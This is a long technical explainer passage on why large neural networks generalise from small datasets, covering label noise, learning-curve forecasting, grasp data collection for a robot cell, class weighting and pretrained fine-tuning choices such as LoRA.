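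The solution depends on the starting weights. From (4, 0), the same procedure ends at (4.2, 0.4), which also fits exactly but keeps most of the arbitrary starting value. With more examples and more weights, gradient descent on a linear model still only adds multiples of the training inputs to its starting weights. If it starts from zero, it finds the smallest weights that fit the examples.

Preferring small weights is sensible when many features each matter a little, but not when only the first feature matters, as in the rule (5, 0). In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) studied a large regression problem with more weights than examples. They calculated that if training ends at a random exact fit instead of the one with the smallest weights, the expected test error rises by the square of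 the distance between the two.

Neural networks for handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. Starting from larger or smaller random weights produced networks that all fitted the training data but differed in the overall size of their weights. The test loss grew roughly as the cube of that size, so doubling the size multiplied the loss by about eight. Part of this increase may come from overconfidence, although test accuracy changed too.

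### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network's output isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, so the argument about gradients doesn't apply directly. Belkin describes a case where it approximately applies. If every layer is very wide and the starting weights are suitably random, the output is almost linear in the weights near the starting point. Gradient descent then behaves much as it does in the two-weight example and finds weights that fit the data and are close to the starting weights.

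A wide network's output stops being nearly linear in its weights if even one layer is narrow, or if a nonlinear function is applied to the final output. In 2021, Belkin considered it an open question whether this linear approximation could explain how networks generalise in practice.

Gradient descent may not be the main reason large networks generalise, since they do so with many optimisers and loss functions. This led Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, to study a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data. They proved that such a network still generalises if a much smaller network could explain the data. The small network can be built into the large one in so many ways that most of the large networks that fit the data behave almost like the small one.

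If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error is at most about wdWD / n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. This is a large improvement on counting weights, but it still doesn't help the bracket cell. With 700 picks the bound is above 400, and it is only informative beyond 300,000 examples. This learner is also impractical, because finding a random network that fits would take far too long.

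These proofs give reasons to expect that a large network can generalise, but no useful guarantee for a network of ordinary size trained with an ordinary optimiser on a few hundred real images. To find out whether such a network generalises, engineers depend on experiments and their own test picks.

### What wrong labels do

A network that fits its training data exactly also fits any wrong labels in it. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify this overfitting by the network's error on new data as the training set grows without limit and the share of wrong labels stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest level any model could reach, tempered if it settles between that level and the error from guessing, and catastrophic if the network ends up no better than guessing.

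In one study, researchers flipped a share of the training labels and trained ResNets, a common type of image network, to tell photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles. The networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Their overfitting was tempered, meaning that the error on correctly labelled test photographs settled at roughly the share of flipped labels, and more data did not remove it. A nearest-neighbour model, which is much simpler, shows how this can happen. It copies the label of the most similar training example, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, about 10% of the labels it copies are wrong, however many examples there are.

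Stopping training early largely avoided the damage from wrong labels. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets whose training stopped at the best moment approached zero error as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. In a smaller experiment, a network's test error came close to the best possible early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. An engineer can use a validation set to find when to stop, provided its labels are reliable.

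Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that overfitting is tempered for deep networks whose weights can only be 0 or 1, meaning that it raises the error on new data but not to the level of guessing. This holds both for the smallest network that fits the training data and for a random one that fits. If 5% of the training labels are wrong at random, the network disagrees with about 9.5% of new labels that contain the same kind of errors, which means it is wrong on about 5% of new examples when checked against correct labels. If the errors depend on the input, they proved only that the disagreement is at most about 18%.

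Labelling errors in grasping depend on the input. For instance, if a gripper reading counts two entangled parts as one, the wrong labels occur in tangled scenes. Because failures are rare, even a low error rate can also make many of the recorded failures false. Suppose the bracket cell records 10,000 picks, of which 100 truly fail, and the sensor gets 1% of the labels wrong at random. It will record 99 good picks as failures and miss one real failure, so half of the 198 recorded failures will be false. Checking those 198 by hand would be far less work than recording another 10,000 picks.

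#### When overfitting is benign

Benign overfitting occurs under narrow conditions. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) analyses a method that averages the training labels, weighting each by 1 / distance^β so that near examples count most. For inputs with d dimensions, its overfitting is benign only when β equals d. With a larger β, each wrong label distorts predictions in the region around it. With a smaller β, distant examples have too much influence and overfitting can be catastrophic.

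According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks require many more input dimensions than examples. A depth patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which seems enough for 700 picks, but patches that show one kind of bracket vary in far fewer ways, mostly in position, tilt and overlap. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that, for extremely wide networks of a standard type, the extra error from fitting noise is proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of directions in which the inputs vary. The total error from noise is twice the noise variance when d = 1 and 1.1 times the noise variance when d = 10.

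Methods that fit the same wrong labels can differ widely in accuracy on new inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained five methods on 4,096 examples, with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped depending on the input. All five fitted the training labels almost perfectly, including the flipped ones. On new inputs, the error rate was 13.1 percentage points above the unavoidable rate for a single full-depth decision tree, 12.5 points above it for a nearest-neighbour model, and only 0.5 points above it for a random forest, which averages many trees. The forest had also memorised the wrong labels, but they hardly affected its predictions on new inputs.

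Nikolaou derives a way of choosing between candidate models from this difference. The engineer splits the data in half, trains each candidate once on each half, and compares the two copies on new inputs, which need no labels. If the copies often disagree, the predictions depend on which examples happened to be in the training data. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the accuracy lost through wrong choices was 60% lower than with the usual method of testing on held-out labelled data.

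This method would suit a robot cell, whose camera produces unlabelled depth images all day. However, it can rate very crude models as excellent, because a model that predicts success for every pick never disagrees with itself. It also fails when labelling errors go mostly in one direction, as they do when a sensor records entangled parts as successes. In that case, Nikolaou recommends correcting for the noise and going back to held-out labels.

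### The same network on less and less data

Most experiments on large networks had varied the size of the network and kept the data fixed. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) also varied the amount of data, from full image collections down to a few examples per class. They used two collections of handwritten characters, the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks ranged from simple fully connected ones to large ResNets. They chose the best learning rate separately for each network and dataset size. They trained on 90% of the available examples, used the other 10% for such choices, and measured the results on separate images.

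On the smallest ImageNet subset, which had about 2.3 training images per class, a ResNet with four times the usual number of channels, and so 16 times as many weights, did no worse than the standard version. The width that came close to the best result was also about the same for 10,000 images as for 1.2 million, so a small dataset was no reason to choose a small network. However, with two or three images per class, both the wide and the standard network were far less accurate than networks trained on the full dataset.

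The error curves showed no clear double-descent peak. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 had a visible kink near the point of interpolation, but there was little or no kink elsewhere.

Bornschein and colleagues also found that architectures kept their ranking as the training subset grew, and no two performance curves crossed by more than the variation between training runs. They used 30 runs per setting on the smaller collections and five on ImageNet. They proposed that this stable ranking holds generally for networks well past the point of interpolation, but knew of no theory to support the hypothesis. The differences between networks were often clearer on medium-sized subsets than on the full data, so a team could compare designs on a subset and keep the winner.

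The hypothesis only covers datasets drawn from the same source. A network that wins on ImageNet need not win on depth images of brackets.

Every ImageNet network trained for 250,000 steps of 256 images, whatever the size of the subset, so using less data did not reduce the computation. With the smallest subset, about 2,300 images, the network saw each image roughly 28,000 times. The team also tested an automatic stopping rule, which ended training after four to seven times fewer steps with 128,000 images than with the full set.

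#### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

On small subsets, the networks soon fitted all their training images. After that, their error rate on new images stayed nearly flat, but their cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, rose steeply. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. The loss rose because the networks made about as many mistakes as before, but with increasing confidence.

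Bornschein and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, an existing method. A classification network computes a raw score z for each possible answer, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the bracket network gives one pick a score of 4 for "holds" and 0 for "slips". With T = 1, the probability of holding is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 98.2%. With T = 2, it is e² / (e² + 1) = 88.1%. If 88% of such picks hold, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the average cross-entropy from about 0.50 to 0.37, although the network still predicts "holds".

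The engineer finds T by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out examples, without changing the weights. Since T is a single number, a few hundred held-out picks may be enough, if they include some failures. After this correction, the cross-entropy in the experiments was as steady as the error rate, even for networks far larger than their datasets.

With only two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes which of two picks scores higher, so the robot's choice between candidates and the AUC stay the same. It does affect decisions based on a fixed threshold. A cell that attempts only picks with at least a predicted 95% chance of holding would attempt this pick before the correction and skip it afterwards.

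### Support and challenges since 2020

Linse and Martinetz (2022), in *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, tested the effect of network size alone. They trained networks of 11, 43 and 140 million weights without the usual aids of pretraining, augmentation and weight penalties. Every network fitted its training images perfectly. After training on 20 images each of motorbikes and aeroplanes, the largest network told the two apart in about 95% of new photographs.

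On harder tasks, the results ranged from respectable to very poor:

| Task | Training images per class | Smallest network | Best network | Older method with hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aircraft models | 67 | 49.9% | 68.8% | 48.7% |
| 200 bird species | 30 | 22.7% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 196 car models | about 42 | 20.3% | 24.3% | 69.5% |

The smallest network was never clearly the best, but the largest was not always the best either, as the 43-million-weight network won on birds and cars. The order of the networks on a task hardly depended on the number of training images, as in Bornschein and colleagues' experiments. The car results show that a network can be nearly useless even when its size does no harm, while a method with better built-in assumptions reaches 69.5% from the same photographs.

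A recent experiment contradicts the advice to use large networks. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained five versions of the object detector YOLO11, with 2.6 million to 57 million weights, to find rooftop solar panels in aerial pictures of Madagascar. They did 180 training runs, using 897 to 8,977 images and three image resolutions, with three runs of each combination. The second-smallest version scored highest. The smallest scored 0.459 out of 1, which was lower by less than the variation between runs, and the three larger versions did worse. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Brigato and Iocchi, in which small networks beat larger ones on CIFAR-10 when there were fewer than 160 images per class.

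The disagreement may come from the training procedure. Bornschein and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every network and kept the number of steps high. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi trained all five versions at the same learning rate for 50 passes through the data, which is only about 700 steps for 897 images. Larger networks may have needed different settings or longer training. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi attribute their result to the ratio of weights to data, but this fits badly with a ResNet that did no worse with 16 times as many weights on 2,300 images. The tasks also differ, since a detector has to locate small objects and not just name them.

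A plant with one afternoon to train a detector is closer to Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi's situation. It can't count on the large model performing better under a standard recipe, and the small one runs faster, which leaves time to check more candidate picks. It makes sense to train both and compare them on validation data. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi found that resolution mattered more than model size. With a tenth of the images, raising the resolution from 416 to 1,280 pixels helped about as much as using all the images at 416.

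### The limit: the same source

The theory and experiments above concern new examples from the same source as the training examples. Belkin states this assumption explicitly, and the test images in the experiments came from the same collections as the training images. The theory does not guarantee that a network will work with a new object, another camera or different lighting. On GraspNet-1Billion, for example, networks do worse on novel objects.

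One cause of such failures is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a clue that correlates with the right answer in the recordings but doesn't cause it. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting in that the clue also works on held-out data from the same recordings. The roadside detector that failed in a real car had most likely learned a shortcut.

Suppose that picks near the floor of the bin in the bracket cell often fail because the fingers hit the floor before closing properly. The camera hangs at a fixed height, so these brackets are also the farthest from it. A network can predict failures from the space below the fingertips, which is the real cause, or from the distance to the camera. Both rules work on the training picks and on the 150 test picks. If a technician then raises the camera by 10 cm to make room for a taller bin, every bracket is farther away, and a network that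 learned the distance rule rejects good picks at the top of the pile.

The two-weight model shows why a preference for small weights doesn't stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Let x₁ be the space under the fingertips in centimetres, and x₂ the bracket height that the software computes from the camera distance. Suppose x₁ = x₂ in every recording and the true score of a grasp is 2x₁. Then any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds (1, 1), which gives equal weight to the cause and the shortcut. Raising the camera without updating the software lowers x₂ by 10 for every bracket. A grasp with 12 cm of space should score 24, but the model now gives it 12 + 2 = 14.

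A few dozen picks with the camera at two other heights would change these weights, but another 10,000 with the camera in its old position would not, because x₁ and x₂ would still be equal in all of them.

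## Deciding which grasps to collect, and how many

Engineers can estimate how much more data would help before they collect it. They train the network on part of the data they have, then on a larger part, and measure how fast the error falls.

### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error on new examples against the number n of examples it trained on. For many tasks the curve roughly follows a power law with a floor:

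error = a · n^(−b) + c

The constant a sets the scale and b sets how fast the error falls. The floor c is the error that would remain no matter how many more examples of the same kind were collected, for instance because the depth camera can't see oil on a bracket. According to Bornschein and colleagues, Hestness and others showed in 2017 that a power law fitted to the error of language models and image networks on small training sets predicts their error on larger ones.

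Suppose the engineers have 1,150 labelled attempts and keep 150 as a test set. After training on 500 attempts, the network misjudges 20% of the test picks, and after 1,000 it misjudges 14%. If c is zero, doubling the data multiplies the error by 0.7, so b = log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51. Another doubling to 2,000 should bring the error to 9.8%. Reaching 1% means cutting the 14% by a factor of 14, which takes 14^(1/b) ≈ 169 times as many examples, or about 169,000. Collecting that many at 9 seconds per attempt would take the robot nearly 18 days of continuous operation.

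Two points always fit a power law exactly, so they can't show whether the law holds. It is better to train on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 attempts, draw several random subsets of each smaller size, and tune the learning rate separately for each size. On logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line with slope −b, and a floor makes the curve flatten.

### Why long forecasts fail

The forecast of 169,000 assumed that c is zero. The table fits the same two measurements with three different floors.

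| Floor c | Exponent b | Error at 2,000 | Error at 10,000 | Error at 169,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 9.8% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.58 | 10.0% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 0.74 | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At 2,000 examples the forecasts differ by only 0.6 points, and it would take a test set of roughly 10,000 picks to tell them apart. These measurements are therefore enough to make a sensible decision about the next 1,000 attempts, but we can conclude almost nothing from them about the 1% target.

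Small test sets make the estimate even less reliable. On 150 test picks, error rates of 20% and 14% mean 30 and 21 mistakes. If the counts had been 27 and 24, a change of three picks in each test, the same calculation would give 12 billion examples to reach 1% error. If they had been 33 and 18, it would give 17,000.

Real curves are uneven too. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes training one pretrained robot model further on increasing numbers of demonstrations that people had recorded with hand-held grippers. The robot succeeded in 37.5% of trials after 400 demonstrations, 65% after 800, 70% after 1,600 and 85% after 3,200, with no further gain at 6,400. Extrapolating from the first two results would have predicted a failure rate of 6% at 6,400 demonstrations, but the actual rate was around 15%.

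The exponent also depends on how precise the task is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a hole. With 10 mm of clearance, b was 0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 mm, b was 0.19, and the same improvement would take 38 times as many. They estimated that no amount of data would make this system work with a clearance below 2.35 mm.

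Removing the wrist camera raised that limit to 3.85 mm. It fell to 1.27 mm when the network learned from a demonstrator program that pushed the peg straight in, instead of one that hesitated and realigned at the hole. The direct program failed about half the time at 5 mm, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes, which were easier to imitate. On another task, a small network showed no regular learning curve until they enlarged it. The experiments were all simulated, with one training run per point, but they suggest checking the camera, the demonstrations and the network size before collecting ten times as much data.

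Distribution shift can also break a forecast, since a curve fitted to matt brackets gives no estimate of the error on a shiny delivery.

### Variety before repetition

The n in the formula has to be the number of different examples of whatever will vary in use, such as piles of brackets. If the engineers draw 125 and 250 attempts at random from all their recordings, both subsets will include nearly every pile, and the curve will mostly show how much further attempts on the same piles help. To find out what new piles would add, they need to make the smaller subsets by leaving out whole piles, and test on piles that appear in none of the subsets.

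*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* separated the effects of varying objects and varying environments, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 robot trials. The main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. One experiment varied only the objects, another used the same object in 32 environments, and a third used 32 environments with a different object in each. For the second and third experiments, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each environment.

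On new objects and environments, the gap between the networks' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training objects, environments or object-environment pairs. It did not follow a power law in the number of demonstrations. With 64 objects spread over 16 environments, performance on both tasks stopped improving after about 800 of roughly 6,400 demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 object-environment pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

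The team tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments in one afternoon, and the robot then succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials with new objects in new places. That is impressive for an afternoon's work, but a failure rate of about one in ten is far too high for the bracket cell, which can tolerate only one stop in 630 attempts. The team's fitted law predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 each. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it assumes a floor of zero because six points per curve were too few to estimate one.

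Later experiments also found that variety matters. For *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), researchers trained 76 networks on two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, with 1 to 16 objects. Halving the number of demonstrations clearly hurt performance with 4 kinds of rubbish but hardly mattered with 16. Each further object brought a smaller gain, and a simple law described these gains only approximately. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that, for a model that learns many tasks, the number of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations of each.

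Variety costs time, because somebody has to tip out a fresh pile or fetch another object. The survey formula for clustered data, which gave the number of independent examples a dataset is worth, also gives the best number of attempts per pile:

m = √((time per new pile / time per attempt) · (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If a fresh pile takes a minute, an attempt takes 9 seconds and ρ is 0.1, the result is about 8 attempts per pile. The robot then collects nearly four times as many independent examples per hour as it would with 100 attempts per pile. The number is only a rough guide for training data, because nobody knows ρ in advance, but 5 or 12 attempts would do almost as well.

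#### Which kind of variety

Demonstrations for a robot cell could vary in lighting, surface finish, pile depth or camera height, but the budget won't cover every factor. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate learning curve to each one. For lighting, the researchers remove all the demonstrations with unusual lighting, add them back in steps, train a network at each step and measure its success across the full range of conditions. A power law fitted to as few as four of these points then predicts how much, for example, 100 more demonstrations with varied lighting would improve success. They repeat this for the other factors and spend the budget on the one with the largest predicted gain.

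In five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen in this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%. Spreading them equally over all factors gave 55.4%, and using them all on the condition with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%. The worst condition can be a poor choice because more data may not help there. On real robots, the gain over other strategies was up to 26%.

Drawing the curves requires no new demonstrations, but it does require several training runs per factor and a test of each trained network. Zha and colleagues ran about 4,000 trials per network in simulation but only about 15 on the real robot, so the curves from the real robot were noisy. Comparing the network's internal representations instead of running trials worked almost as well and required no robot time.

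### Scaling laws from robot companies

Companies have drawn learning curves for the much larger datasets they use to pretrain general robot models before teaching them a particular task. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports tests on four household tasks, such as storing shoes, in homes and with objects that the model had never seen. The robot succeeded in 26% of trials without pretraining on recorded movements, 53% with 2,500 hours of recordings, and 75% with 20,000 hours.

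Xiaomi's researchers see no sign of saturation, since the last doubling of the data still added 6 points to the success rate. But the failure rate fell only from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold, a b of about 0.3. If that curve continued without a floor, reaching a 1% failure rate would take about 800 million hours of recordings. General data of this kind can be a good starting point, but the last few points of reliability have to come from another source.

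The robotics company Generalist made the most explicit claim about scaling in November 2025. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of manipulation. The company measured error as the difference between the predicted and the recorded next movement. It reports that, after further training on a task, this error follows a power law in the amount of pretraining data, for tasks from clothes handling to logistics. The published formula includes no minimum error. Both *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* and Xu and colleagues found that such errors do not reliably track success on the task. Generalist also compared models on real robots, without telling the testers which was which, and more pretraining gave higher success rates. Like the academic teams, it found that data quality and diversity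 mattered more than volume.

Generalist reported in April 2026 that its next model, GEN-1, pretrained on over half a million hours of data, averaged 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-0 had averaged 64%, and a version without pretraining 19%. Besides using more data, the company had improved its algorithms and added learning from the robot's own experience, so the improvement over GEN-0 can't be attributed to data alone. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 83% success on ten short tasks after five minutes of data for each.

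All these curves describe improvement before a robot goes into service. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not directly cover a robot that keeps learning afterwards.

### Robots that collect their own grasps

A robot that labels its own grasp attempts needs no demonstrator, but early projects used a great deal of robot time. Pinto and Gupta's robot grasped objects from its training set 73% of the time after 700 hours of attempts. Sergey Levine and colleagues collected 800,000 attempts on 14 robots, and their system reached 90% success on unseen objects.

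In *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019), Lars Berscheid and colleagues limited themselves to one weekend with one robot. The arm moved wooden cylinders from one bin to another and back, so nobody had to refill a bin, and the gripper's force sensor labelled every attempt. An attempt took less than 10 seconds, about a fifth of the time in Pinto and Gupta's project. After 23,000 attempts in about 60 hours, the robot's success rate was 96.6% when it took 10 cylinders from a bin of 20.

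Random grasping would have been a poor way to spend the weekend. For each image the robot could choose among 96,000 combinations of position, rotation and finger opening, and a random choice worked about 3% of the time. In 23,000 random attempts it would have recorded about 690 successes, one every five minutes. Berscheid and colleagues therefore made only the first 1,000 attempts at random, which would have yielded about 30 successes. From then on the network kept training while the robot worked, and its latest predictions guided most of the choices:

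| Rule for choosing the next grasp | Attempts |
|---|---|
| One of the five grasps with the highest predicted success | 9,430 |
| Any grasp, with a chance proportional to its predicted success | 8,830 |
| Any grasp, with equal chances | 2,440 |
| The grasp with a predicted success closest to 50% | 1,300 |

The first rule collects successes and also exposes the network's worst mistakes, since any grasp that fails under it is one the network rated highly. The second also tries grasps that the network rates lower. Only the random rule is sure to reach every part of the grasp space, including regions that the network wrongly rates as poor. The last rule targets grasps whose outcome the network can't predict.

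Guided choice of grasps was one of several things that reduced the data needed. The robot also handled only one type of object, and the small network applied what it learned at one place in the bin to every other place. Berscheid and colleagues report no comparison run with random attempts throughout, so how much the choice of attempts contributed is unknown. Its contribution must have been considerable, because a network trained on 690 successes would have had few examples of good grasps to learn from.

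In their test with a second object, the network succeeded on only 68% of attempts with sharp-edged cubes, even though its error had stopped falling after about 20,000 attempts on cylinders. Training on 1,000 attempts with cubes alone gave 72%, while training on both datasets together gave 96%. Collecting the 1,000 cube attempts takes less than three hours, so a plant that introduces a new part should keep its old recordings and add to them.

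### Choosing attempts in a working cell

A bracket cell that already succeeds on 99% of its picks has the opposite problem to Berscheid's robot, because production gives it plenty of successes but few failures. At 400 picks an hour, it records four failures an hour. If the engineers reserve an hour for the robot to try doubtful grasps, and 30% of them fail and take 3 extra seconds each, it records about 109 failures, as many as in 27 hours of production.

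Such failures must cause little damage or delay. If the robot lifts each bracket only a few centimetres, a dropped one falls back into the bin. Berscheid and colleagues also had the gripper squeeze less hard during training than in use, so that grasps far from the centre of mass slipped and the network learned to avoid them.

The failures also have to be informative. After the first few dozen examples, the network learns little from grasps that close on empty air, and more from grasps near the boundary between holding and slipping. A prediction near 50% is an imperfect guide to that boundary, because a grasp on an oily bracket, for example, may really hold half the time, and more attempts won't make its outcome predictable. One way to tell whether the network lacks data or the outcome is random is to train several networks on different subsets of the data and choose grasps on which they disagree.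 Uncertain grasps in the same image mostly provide the same information, so it is better to take one or two from each pile.

Neither rule finds grasps on which all the networks are confidently wrong, so some attempts should stay random. Robin's model also improved once its training data included picks away from the centre of packages.

Choosing attempts in this way makes the learning curve unreliable, because the mix of easy and hard grasps changes as the dataset grows. The engineers need a fixed test set of grasps that the robot chose the same way it will in production.

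Some negative examples can be collected without attempting a grasp. In *Learning to Grasp from a Single Demonstration*, Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues (2018) trained a small network for each of ten toy blocks from one image of a correct grasp, using other crops of that image as negatives. They then added the correct grasps of the other nine blocks as negatives, since a grasp on the wrong block is a failure. Accuracy rose for eight of the ten blocks, from 88.7% to 96.0% for the hardest block. They measured accuracy on image crops, not on picks, but a plant with many similar parts could use the same method without any extra grasp attempts.

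### Training when successes far outnumber failures

Suppose the cell has 10,000 recorded picks, of which 100 failed. A network can reach a low training error by predicting success almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to give each failure a weight of 99 in the loss, so that both outcomes count equally, or to leave out most of the successes. Berscheid and colleagues had few successes early on, so they gave those more weight to bring the outcomes closer to balance. They also added a second weight to penalise predicting success for a grasp that fails. Missing a good grasp matters little when the bin offers many others, but choosing a bad one causes a failed pick.

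Weighting changes the meaning of the network's output. If the weighted network gives a pick a probability q of failing, the real probability p follows from

p / (1 − p) = (1/99) · q / (1 − q)

An output of 50% therefore means a real risk of 1%, and an output of 90% means about 8%. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the robot still picks the safest one, but a rule such as "skip any pick with more than a 5% risk" needs corrected outputs. The weighting has added a constant (ln 99, or about 4.6) to the network's score for failure, and temperature scaling can't remove it because it only divides the score.

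Giving 100 failures more weight in training does not provide more examples of failure. With a weight of 99, each unusual failure counts as much as 99 ordinary picks, and so does each success that the sensor recorded as a failure.

Berscheid and colleagues dealt with wrong labels by training twice. After the first round, they reduced the weight of every attempt whose label disagreed with the network's prediction. The success rate rose from 95.2% to 96.6%, a difference well within the measurement error. The method is risky in a cell where failures are rare. If the network predicts a 95% chance of success and the pick fails, the failure gets a nineteenth of the weight a success would have got, even if the failure was real. Checking the recorded failures by hand avoids that risk.

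## Starting from a pretrained network

A network that starts from random weights has to learn from the same few hundred picks both how to interpret a depth image and which grasps hold. A pretrained network has already learned most of what it needs to interpret the image. Engineers take a network trained on a large dataset, often for another purpose, and continue training it on their own picks.

### Why fewer labels are enough

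The layers of an image network turn pixels into features, which are numbers that describe what the image shows. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures and later ones to larger shapes, and the last layer outputs a weighted sum of the features. Features learned on one kind of image often work on another because both contain similar patterns, such as the borders between overlapping objects in a kitchen or in a bin of brackets. The small dataset is therefore needed only to learn which existing features predict whether a grasp will hold.

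Suppose a pretrained network has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and one of them is on exactly when a grasp will fail. Finding that feature takes few labelled grasps. If each feature is on for half of all grasps, each label rules out about half of the wrong features, so ten labels leave hardly any. If failures are rare and each feature is on for only 1% of grasps, a success rules out very little, but a failure rules out 99% of the wrong features. Two failures are then usually enough, which at a 1% failure rate means about 200 picks. Real rules combine many features, so a real robot cell needs more labels than this, but still far fewer than if it also had to learn the features.

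The two-weight model from the discussion of gradient descent shows the same effect and its risk. Training on x = (1, 2) with the answer 5 moved the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 2), and from (4, 0) to (4.2, 0.4). Suppose the true rule is (5, 0) and pretraining on a related task left the weights at (4, 0). For the new input (2, 1), the right answer is 10. The pretrained model predicts 8.8 and the model that started at (0, 0) predicts 4, although both fit the training example exactly. If the true rule is (1, 2), however, the right answer is 4, and the pretrained model is wrong.

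Generalist has published some evidence that large robot models mostly reuse what they already contain. Ten training steps on a new task changed the weights of its GEN-1.5 model by less than 0.15%. This is weak evidence, because very wide networks can fit new data with tiny changes even from random weights. In a more convincing test, the company put a single demonstration in the model's input without changing the weights, and the robot averaged 59% success on ten short tasks. The company doesn't say how many attempts the average is based on.

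### Which weights to train

ViT-Base, a common image network, has about 85.8 million weights in 12 layers and outputs 768 features. Engineers who start from a pretrained copy have to decide how much of it to change.

Researchers can freeze the pretrained encoder and train only a new output layer that combines its 768 features into one score. With a constant term, that layer has 769 weights. Because the frozen encoder never changes, they can calculate each image's features once, store them, and train the output layer in seconds.

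They can also continue gradient descent on all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. They usually set a lower learning rate for the pretrained layers than for the new one, so that the first steps don't overwrite useful features.

Low-rank updates, often called LoRA, fall between the two. They keep each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learn a correction to it. In the notation of Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, a layer with input x gives the output

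h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

where α is a fixed scale. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, so the correction has r(d + k) weights instead of dk. A typical choice in ViT-Base is to correct two matrices per layer, each 768 × 768. With r = 8, a correction has 12,288 weights where the full matrix has 589,824, and the 24 corrections together have 294,912.

| What the engineers train | Trained weights | Trained weights per label, with 700 picks |
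|---|---|---|
| Output layer on a frozen encoder | 769 | 1.1 |
| Output layer and low-rank updates (r = 8) | 295,681 | 422 |
| Everything | 85.8 million | 123,000 |

Even the smallest option, training only the output layer, can generalise poorly. With 769 weights and 700 picks, the output layer is very close to the peak of the double-descent curve, so it needs a penalty on large weights, with the penalty's strength chosen on the validation set.

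With tens of labels, a frozen encoder is usually the only sensible choice. With hundreds, it is still the one to try first, but low-rank updates are worth comparing with it, especially if the images look unlike those used in pretraining, as depth images do. With thousands, full fine-tuning usually does best, and low-rank updates are a substitute when the graphics card has too little memory for it. These are rules of thumb. When failures are rare, it is better to count failures than picks, because a set of 5,000 picks with 50 failures has only tens of the examples that matter most for training.

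A wrong choice usually shows in the errors on the training and validation sets:

| What the engineers see | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors are high, and more labels barely help | The frozen features lack something the task needs | Train more of the network, or pretrain it on closer images |
| Training error is near zero, validation error is much higher and changes with the random subset | Too many trained weights for the labels | Freeze more of the network |
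| Training loss is flat, but both errors are high with low-rank updates | Learning rate too low, or r too small | Raise the learning rate, then r |
| Validation error jumps in the first steps and never recovers | Learning rate too high for the pretrained layers | Lower it, or train the output layer first |

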